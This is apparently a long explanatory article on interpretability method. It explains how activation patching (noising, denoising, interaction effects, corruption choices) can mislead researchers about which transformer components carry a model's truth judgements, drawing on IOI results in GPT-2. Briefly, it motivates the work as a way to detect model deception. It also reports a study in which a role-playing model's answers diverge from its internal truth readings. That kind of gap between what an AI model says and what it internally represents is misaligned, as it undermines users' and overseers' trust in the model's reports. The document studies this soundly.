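# Pitfalls of activation patching in locating the components that carry a language model's beliefs

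## How activation patching works, and what it would take to show that a component carries a belief

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Researchers run a language model on one input and store one of its internal states. They then run the model on a second input and, partway through, replace the matching state with the stored one. If the output moves towards what the first input would have produced, that state played some part in the model's different responses to the two inputs. Other names for the method include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

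Some researchers use activation patching to look for a language model's beliefs. They want to know where the model judges a statement to be true or false, and whether it uses that judgement when it answers. They are interested partly because a reliable way to read what a model takes to be true would help detect deception. Patching effects are easy to measure, but a large effect is weaker evidence of a belief than it appears.

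### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turn each token into a vector. The model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network), which works on each position separately. If the stream holds a vector *x* and the heads of a layer together produce *y*, the next part of the model receives *x* + *y*. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

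Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so anything the model has computed about a statement must reach the last position to affect the next word. A component here means any part of the model that a researcher can patch: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or the residual stream at one layer and one token.

### One patching experiment, step by step

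*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) includes the statements "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada". The full prompt gives two other city statements with their correct labels, then one of this pair, then the words "This statement is:". The model should continue with TRUE for Toronto and FALSE for Chicago. In this example, the Toronto prompt is the clean input, which shows the behaviour of interest, and the Chicago prompt is the corrupted input, which reverses it.

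1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt. Store one state, say the residual stream at layer 15 above the full stop that ends the statement. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt and record its output. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the model on the Chicago prompt again, but at layer 15 and at that full stop put in the stored Toronto state. Let all later computation proceed from there as usual. This is the patched run.
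4. Compare the outputs of the three runs.
5. Repeat for every other layer and position, or for every head, to get a map of where a patch matters.

The positions have to line up for this to work, so the two city names should take up the same number of tokens.

Researchers usually compare the outputs by the logit difference, here the logit of TRUE minus the logit of FALSE. (A difference of log probabilities comes to the same thing, because the normalising term is common to both words and cancels.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 in the patched run. The normalised score is

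(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Scores can also fall outside this range. A patched logit difference of −3 gives about −0.17, which means the patch made the model more confident in FALSE than it was without the patch, and a difference of +5 gives about 1.17. If the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is tiny and inflates any effect. If the model gets the clean prompt wrong, the denominator can be negative, and a higher score then means a worse answer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) handles that case by taking the absolute value of the denominator.

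The patch just described is called denoising. The researcher puts a clean state into the corrupted run and looks for what restores the behaviour. In noising, the researcher puts the corrupted (Chicago) state into the clean (Toronto) run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. Under the same formula, 1 now means no damage and 0 means a complete reversal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two methods are not symmetric.

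The logit difference between the right and wrong words is a better measure of a patch's effect than the probability of the right word, though the probability is easier to grasp. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, which shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise the probability of a word by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels any effect that raises both words' logits equally, such as that of a component that only detects that a label should come next. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) also recommend the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer.

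This score can overstate what a patch restores on true/false prompts. Suppose a patch only scrambles the Chicago run, so that the model no longer prefers TRUE or FALSE. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0, giving a score of 2/6, or 0.33. A third of the effect seems to have come back, although the patch has restored no judgement. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals the problem.

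Even a sound score of 0.75 does not show that layer 15 itself produced the patched information, because the residual stream there contains everything that earlier layers have written at that position. Patching the output of a single head or MLP layer supports a more specific claim. Path patching is more specific still, because it lets the changed output of one component reach only a chosen target, while the other routes keep their original values. At any level of detail, patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both city prompts ask for the same kind of label, so a component that holds that request has the same content in both runs, and swapping it has no effect even though the model may need it to answer.

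### The standard test case: indirect object identification

To check a patching method, researchers need a behaviour whose mechanism is already partly known. They usually use indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object higher than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

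To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated random ones, which keeps the grammar but removes the information needed to pick a name. They worked backwards from the output by path patching and found a circuit, a set of components that together perform the task. It has 26 heads in seven classes, four of which come up often in the patching literature.

Name mover heads act at the last position, where they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues fed the heads the internal vectors of many names. The input name was among the top five tokens in the head's output in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

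The name movers attend to the right name because of the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), four heads in earlier layers. These attend to the second "John" and write a signal that makes the name movers attend less to the subject. When the researchers patched that signal, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The signal encodes both the name to avoid and its first position in the sentence, and the position has the larger effect. The three remaining classes of heads mostly detect that "John" has occurred twice.

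Two negative name mover heads attend to the same names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, by replacing their outputs with averages, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They labelled the eight strongest of these as backup name mover heads.

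Researchers still use IOI as a benchmark, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), but its circuit is only partly known. With every other head averaged out, the circuit's 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly the whole effect. A method that disagrees with the published circuit therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

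IOI doesn't require the model to hold a belief, because the right answer depends on which name occurs twice and not on whether anything is true. The name movers still have large patching effects because they write the answer word, so a large effect alone doesn't show that a component carries a belief. In the city prompts, a head that copied the word TRUE to the last position could have an equally large effect, even if the judgement about Toronto were formed elsewhere.

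### What a belief-bearing component would have to do

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal state would have to meet before it was worth calling a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree, and they do not claim that any model has beliefs. Some critics object that a language model shouldn't be described in terms of belief because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it, since keeping track of truth may be a good way to predict text.

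The first is accuracy. A reading of the state should be mostly right on claims that the model can be expected to know. Accuracy alone is easy to achieve, as their earlier work on probes had shown. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's internal states. One set of truth probes scored above 80% on common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences with "not".

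Coherence addresses that failure. "Chicago is in Canada" and "Chicago is not in Canada" should get opposite readings, a paraphrase should get the same reading as the original, and the method should extend to sentences joined by "and". Uniformity requires that one way of reading the model's state work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently for every topic would still track truth in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs in a new domain.

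The last condition, use, requires the model to draw on the state as a belief when it produces its output. Their illustration is a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a researcher pushes its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. In this example, the intervention has to change the model's recommendation, which doesn't contain the words TRUE or FALSE, and not just a true/false label.

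Patching provides evidence about use but almost none about the other three, which require readings across many statements. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a sharper account of use. She divides a model into the part that produces a state and the part that reads it, and sets three criteria for saying that the state represents a property such as grammatical number or, in this case, truth.

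The information condition requires that knowing the state h reduce uncertainty about the property Z by enough. This reduction is the mutual information I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H measures uncertainty. A probe that predicts Z well on unseen inputs is enough to show that the condition holds, because its error sets an upper bound on H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known.

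For Harding, saying that a model uses the information about a property Z in its state means that reducing that information, while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, should make the output worse in a way that fits Z. If Z is truth, the model should drift towards even odds between TRUE and FALSE. Its performance would also drop if it stopped producing labels altogether, but that would be no evidence about truth.

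The misrepresentation criterion requires that the state can be wrong. If the model mislabels a statement, setting the state to the correct value should fix the mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this criterion redundant, since any representation of truth could assign the wrong value, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out of its list. The criterion still suggests patching on the statements that the model gets wrong, which most patching studies don't do.

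The city pair has difficulty meeting the condition "leave everything else as it was", because patching the Toronto state into the Chicago run replaces everything the state contains. Besides a truth judgement, that could include the entity (which city the sentence is about), the instruction (what the model has to do with the statement) or the answer word (the token about to be output). Marks and Tegmark separate truth from compliance for a similar reason. A model that names the wrong country because the prompt asked for a wrong answer has followed an instruction, but its answer is still false.

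Further prompts can distinguish the four. The table assumes that the state under test carries exactly one of them, that later layers use it, and that the model gives the wrong label when asked to. The patched run always uses the original Chicago prompt, for which the unpatched answer is FALSE. Each cell shows whether the patch is expected to change the answer to TRUE.

| Prompt that supplies the stored state | State carries the city | State carries the truth judgement | State carries the instruction | State carries the answer word |
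|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada; give the right label | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Chicago is in the United States; give the right label | no | yes | no | yes |
| Chicago is in Canada; give the wrong label | no | no | yes | yes |
| Toronto is in Canada; give the wrong label | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first row is the original experiment, where the city, the truth judgement and the answer word all give the same result, so no score from that pair can tell them apart. Each column has a different pattern across the four rows, but real states are likely to be mixtures, which will blur the patterns. The table also cannot rule out properties that accompany truth on simple facts, such as "true and easily verifiable online" and "believed by most Westerners", which Herrmann and Levinstein mention.

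The distinction matters because what a model says can differ from what its internal states indicate. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, and it took on the assigned identity in 98.4% of its answers to identity questions. They then used a truth probe to score claims that are false today but that the figure would have endorsed, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training raised the score of those claims by 0.05. (They use "belief" as an operational shorthand, without claiming that the model literally holds any.) The result shows that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its internal states, but it does not establish that the model still relied on its older judgement of the claims, because a probe detects information without showing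 whether the model uses it.

A component carries a belief if its state encodes whether the model takes a claim to be true, and later computation uses that information for more than producing the answer word. A patching score can mislead researchers about this in four ways. If the corrupted input changes the entity or the answer word along with the truth of the statement, patching identifies components that carry the entity or the answer word instead. Patching in only one direction shows either what restores the answer or what breaks it, and the two can point to different components. Later components can compensate for one that a researcher has removed, as the backup name movers do, so that a component that matters looks dispensable. Subspace patching, which replaces only chosen directions within a state, can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

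## Mathematical analysis: what noising and denoising each measure

Noising and denoising both swap one component's state between two runs, but their results agree only if the component's contribution simply adds to everything else the model computes. If later layers combine that contribution with other information, the two directions can disagree completely, and a researcher who patches in only one of them will miss part of the mechanism.

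### Three toy circuits

Suppose that two components, A and B, feed a third component, C, which sets the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and the researcher patches only A. The noising effect is the clean output minus the output after setting A to 0 in the clean run. The denoising effect is the output after setting A to 1 in the corrupted run, minus the corrupted output. (On the normalised scale used for the Toronto and Chicago prompts, the denoising effect is the score itself and the noising effect is 1 minus the score.)

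| How C combines A and B | Clean run (A=1, B=1) | A noised (A=0, B=1) | A denoised (A=1, B=0) | Corrupted run (A=0, B=0) | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: 1 only if both are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A is equally important in the OR and AND circuits, and the numbers in the table would be the same for B. But noising alone would suggest that A does nothing in the OR circuit, and denoising alone would suggest that it does nothing in the AND circuit. Noising and denoising agree only for the average.

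Judging a simple statement can involve an AND. For example, the clean prompt might contain "Toronto is in Canada" and the corrupted prompt "Paris is in Japan". One component carries the city, another carries the country, and later layers answer TRUE only if the two match. Restoring only the city in the corrupted run pairs Toronto with Japan, and restoring only the country pairs Paris with Canada. Both pairs are false, so denoising finds neither component, although the model needs both. Noising finds both, since corrupting either one in the clean run turns the answer to FALSE. An OR would arise if two heads each carried the verdict to the last position. Noising one head would not change the answer, because the other would still carry the verdict.

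### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the state is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Both terms depend on which input the rest of the model starts from. A state is sufficient if restoring it recovers the behaviour when the rest of the model starts from the corrupted input, though the model can still use everything the two prompts share. A state is necessary if corrupting it damages the behaviour when the rest starts from the clean input. In the OR circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, and in the AND circuit it is necessary but not sufficient. In the averaging circuit it is strictly neither, because patching it moves the output only halfway.

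A denoised state also contains information computed by earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings (the vectors that represent the words at the input) are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean state already reflects both words. Restoring the head alone is not enough, because "Peace" stays corrupted.

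A head that only writes TRUE at the last position resembles that neuron, because its clean state already reflects the verdict. A high denoising score in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the component carries a belief.

### Redundant causes, and the structures that each direction recovers

Philosophers discussed the OR problem, known as overdetermination, long before activation patching was applied to transformers. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a window. Either rock alone would have broken it. The window would still have broken without Suzy's rock, so a test that removes one rock at a time doesn't count hers as a cause. It doesn't count Billy's either, for the same reason.

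*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research inherits this weakness and so misses some causes. It adds that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. Even if patching a head changes a truth-related state, and patching that state changes the answer, patching the head may not change the answer. A researcher who assembles a circuit from separate links therefore still has to test the whole chain.

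Redundancy also affects automated searches for circuits. One method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and noises one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves that connection corrupted for the rest of the search. In an OR circuit where both inputs are 1, noising the first connection doesn't change the output because the other input keeps it at 1, so ACDC discards that connection. Noising the second connection then does change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the search order.

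Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reproduced this failure in a one-layer transformer with two heads and generalised it. They divide circuits into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates (which sum their inputs). Both noising and denoising recover all the inputs of ADDER gates, but only noising does so for AND gates and only denoising for OR gates. The researchers therefore run both searches and assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do.

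On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the sorting gave plausible results. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while the inputs of OR gates almost all came from heads with the same function, as expected if those inputs are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues then tested the gates by removing inputs. Removing two inputs of the same AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two inputs of the same ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. Removing one input of an OR gate did little damage.

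The labels are less reliable than the logic behind them because they depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many connections and the denoising search keeps few, the comparison will mislabel ADDER inputs as AND inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the two circuits should be the same size. The proportions of the three types also vary with the search method, so they can't be taken as a property of GPT-2. On the same tasks, ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of each type, while a method that learns which connections to keep finds mostly ADDER inputs.

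### The interaction effect

Real components are rarely pure gates, so it helps to have a number for how far the two directions disagree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, take one from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the clean input *a* is the treatment, the corrupted input *a′* is the baseline, and the patched component *M* is the mediator. Y(a, M(a′)) stands for the output on the clean input with the component in its corrupted state. Four runs are needed:

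- Y(a), the clean run
- Y(a, M(a′)), the noised run
- Y(a′, M(a)), the denoised run
- Y(a′), the corrupted run

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). Noising measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). The difference between them is the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′),

so that NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction effect is the part of the noising result that depends on what the rest of the model is carrying at the same time. A transformer always leaves room for it, because the residual stream takes information around any component to later layers, and those layers receive both together.

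For component A in the three toy circuits, the formula gives:

- OR: INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the noising effect is 1 − 1 = 0.
- AND: INT = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1.
- Average: INT = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0, so both effects are 1/2.

A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the model is clean, and a positive one means that it matters more. The invented Toronto and Chicago example can illustrate a negative interaction. The logit difference was +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 in the denoised run, which gives a PIE of 4.5. Suppose that noising the same state in the Toronto run lowers the logit difference only from +4 to +3. The NIE is then 1 and the interaction is −3.5. Denoising that state recovers most of the lost logit difference, but noising it removes little, presumably because similar information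 reaches the output by another route.

These effects add up to the total effect (the change from swapping the whole input) only if the interaction is included. The remaining term is the pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), which measures the effect of switching to the clean input while the component stays corrupted. In the example, it is 3 − (−2) = 5, so the total effect is 4.5 + 5 − 3.5 = 6.

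Statisticians use the term "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses it for the effect measured with the treatment at its baseline, which is the quantity denoising measures. VanderWeele calls that quantity the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment present. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele. An "indirect effect" in a patching paper may therefore mean the quantity measured by noising or the one measured by denoising, and readers can tell which only from the paper's description of the runs.

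The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither works without the other, so the drug's whole effect is interaction. None of that effect passes through the proteins by Pearl's definition, but all of it does by VanderWeele's.

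### Why distance and curvature limit the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output when the input changes from corrupted to clean, and let δ_B be the corresponding change in everything that bypasses the component. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where the component writes to it, into the output score. Then

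|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ between the four runs).

Curvature here means the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope of Ψ changes. Gradually moving the component's output from its corrupted to its clean value changes the score by a total of the PIE if the bypass is corrupted and the NIE if the bypass is clean. These totals can differ only if the slope along the component's direction changes as the bypass moves, which is why the bound depends on curvature.

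The toy circuits can be written as smooth functions that match them when the inputs are 0 or 1. AND becomes A × B, OR becomes A + B − A × B, and the average stays (A + B)/2. The interaction is the coefficient of the product term, which is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. A function without such a term has no interaction, however far apart the two inputs are. In a transformer, product-like terms can come from the attention calculation, the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Attribution patching estimates each patch's effect from a gradient, which takes less compute than activation patching but ignores curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the method's error to nonlinearity in later layers.

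The bound implies that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by each measure and correlating the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. It was lower still in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a task about choosing a later year in GPT-2 XL.

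The pattern fits the bound, though not perfectly. Prompts about gender bias also differ by a single word, but their rank correlation was only 0.603. A rank correlation over every head is a rough measure, because many heads have effects close to zero and their order means little. The values for individual heads are stronger evidence of a real disagreement.

### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

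Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. The table gives some of the results as changes in logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero, and the ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
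|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction (helps detect the repeated name) | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

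Denoising L9H9, which means putting its clean state into a corrupted run, has a larger effect than denoising any other head. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. L9H6 is also a name mover, but noising it increases the logit difference, so a researcher who used only noising would class it among the most harmful heads in the model.

Noising also misses backup heads. Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backup name movers, and four of these behave much like the main name movers. The four rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. A researcher who took the top 26 heads by noising, to match the size of the published circuit, would leave out some of the four.

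Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. The nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads together detect that a name has occurred twice. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. The corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, so restoring one of these heads gives later heads a signal about a repeated name when there is no repeated name for them to use. This is an AND relationship, and nearly all of the heads' effect is interaction.

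In the IOI task, the three heads that rank highest by denoising are the three that copy the answer word, while the noising ranking favours heads that help determine which word is right. If true/false prompts behave the same way, a search for beliefs that used only denoising would favour the components that write TRUE over those that determine whether the statement is true. This is a conjecture, because IOI is one task in one small model and involves no truth judgement.

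### What a head's interaction does not reveal

A negative interaction suggests that something else can do the component's job, but it doesn't identify what. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for these substitutes by noising heads together. If the four name-mover-like backups stand in for the name movers, noising them should have a larger effect once the name movers are corrupted. For three of the four (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the effect changed by at most 0.02. The effect of L10H2, a backup that behaves less like a name mover, rose from +0.05 to +0.31, although its own interaction was only −0.07. The size of a head's interaction therefore didn't reliably indicate whether the head compensated for the name movers.

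Joint patching needs its own measure, the cross-interaction, which is the effect of noising two components together minus the sum of their separate noising effects. Its sign is the opposite of INT's. Noising one input to an OR has no effect, but noising both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. Noising one or both inputs to an AND has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine repetition-detecting heads had a negative value, so noising either head has less effect once the other is noised. That fits an AND, but it would equally fit a chain in which one head passes on what the other supplies.

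The effects of patching single components can also be a poor guide to the effect of patching them together. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a later year, removing one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and removing the next lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. In the IOI task, noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, so noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is noised, they push towards the wrong name, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

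Benchmarks built from artificial models hardly test for any of this. Tracr compiles a hand-written program into transformer weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 129 Tracr programs, and in 99 of them the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the components' contributions are mostly additive. A patching method can therefore do well on these programs and still fail on a trained language model.

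### Whether to remove the interaction or report it

Although the interaction distorts rankings, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report it rather than remove it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who used hypothetical examples to explain what the same quantity could mean in medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*.

The IOI results support the first half of this argument. Ranking heads by PIE removes the interaction, and with it nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction, but this also fails. When the names are swapped, the noising and denoising rankings nearly match, but both place all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of these heads, L5H5, ranks second under noising when the names are unrelated. Agreement between noising and denoising therefore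 does not prove that either has found the whole circuit. Accounting for every interaction exactly would require patching every combination of components, and 144 heads have 2^144 combinations.

Reporting the interaction takes comparatively little compute. The same clean and corrupted runs serve every component, so a researcher who already noises each component needs only one more patched run for each. But the interaction is harder to interpret than the IOI case suggests. The repetition-detecting heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions, yet their cross-interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell such cases apart because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by removing them in groups. Nobody has worked out the components' roles in comparable detail for most truth judgements.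 In those cases, a large interaction is best treated as a reason to patch components jointly, and its sign alone isn't enough to label a component a "backup". The averages also hide considerable variation between prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across pairs was larger than the average.

True/false prompts give another reason to report both directions. In IOI, the clean prompt contains a repeated name and the corrupted one doesn't, so the two play different roles. The Toronto and Chicago prompts are both ordinary statements, and calling Toronto the clean one is a convention. Putting the Chicago state into the Toronto run is noising if Toronto is the clean prompt, but denoising if Chicago is the clean prompt and the score is FALSE minus TRUE. This relabeling swaps PIE and NIE and changes the sign of the interaction, so an OR for the answer TRUE is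 an AND for the answer FALSE. On such a pair, "necessary for TRUE" and "sufficient for FALSE" describe the same measurement, and neither direction is a better measure of the component's real effect.

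## Comparison experiments: how the corrupted input changes which components are found

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted input limits which components an experiment can find.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the corrupted input changes which components are found. Patching between this prompt and its Italian translation finds components that represent the language of the text. Patching between it and "The Louvre is in" finds components that represent the landmark or recall its location. Neither comparison can find a component that represents only that the answer should be a place, because that is true of all three prompts.

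### Ways to corrupt a run

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) corrupted the input without a second prompt, by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, such as those of "Eiffel Tower". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. It lowered the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.47% on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small) had completed correctly. Restoring one clean state at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised the average to 15.0%.

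When Meng and colleagues used noise of only one standard deviation, the corrupted run stayed so close to the clean one that they could hardly measure the effects of single components. The size of "three standard deviations" also depends on which embeddings are used to calculate it. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had gone out of common use, but two papers from 2026 still use it. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes the standard deviation of the whole embedding matrix, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes that of the subject tokens' embeddings.

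The table compares noise with the main alternatives. The first three methods corrupt the input, while the last three replace a component's state during the clean run.

| Corruption | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the subject | most information about which subject the prompt names | the other words, and the kind of answer they call for |
| Matched replacement (Toronto becomes Chicago) | the original subject and whatever depends on it | the sentence form, the task and the kind of subject |
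| Unrelated prompt | the subject, the wording and usually the task | only what the two texts happen to share |
| Zeros | everything in the component's state | the states of all components that don't depend on it |
| Average over many prompts | whatever varies among those prompts | whatever those prompts have in common |
| State resampled from another prompt | whatever differs between the original prompt and the one drawn | whatever the two prompts share |

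Replacing an activation with zeros or an average is a form of deletion, because the replacement doesn't come from a run on another particular input. Deletion can show that the model needs a component whose content is the same in every prompt, such as one that holds the request for a label, but not which part of that content it needs. With resampling, if half the statements in a dataset are true, about half the draws will have the same truth value as the original, so averaging over all draws roughly halves the measured effect of a component that carries only truth.

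### Noise and matched replacement on the same tasks

Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares noise with matched replacement on five tasks: factual recall in GPT-2 XL, IOI and choosing a later year in GPT-2 small, arithmetic in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and completing Python function documentation in a four-layer model. The researchers scored patches by probability, logit difference and KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the clean run's. They tested only denoising, so their results don't show how the choice of corruption affects what noising finds.

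The IOI experiment corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts, either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. It then restored one head at a time and flagged any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

| Corruption | Score | Heads flagged as helpful | Heads flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | logit difference | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
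| Replacement | probability | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | logit difference | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | probability | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |

The two corruptions identify nearly the same heads when effects are scored by logit difference. The only addition with noise is L3H0, a head that detects the repeated name. Noise misses the S-inhibition head L8H10 and the name mover L9H9 when effects are scored by probability or KL divergence. It also marks L0H10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps the model detect the repetition. The lists may exaggerate the disagreement, because a small change can drop a head whose effect is near the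 threshold.

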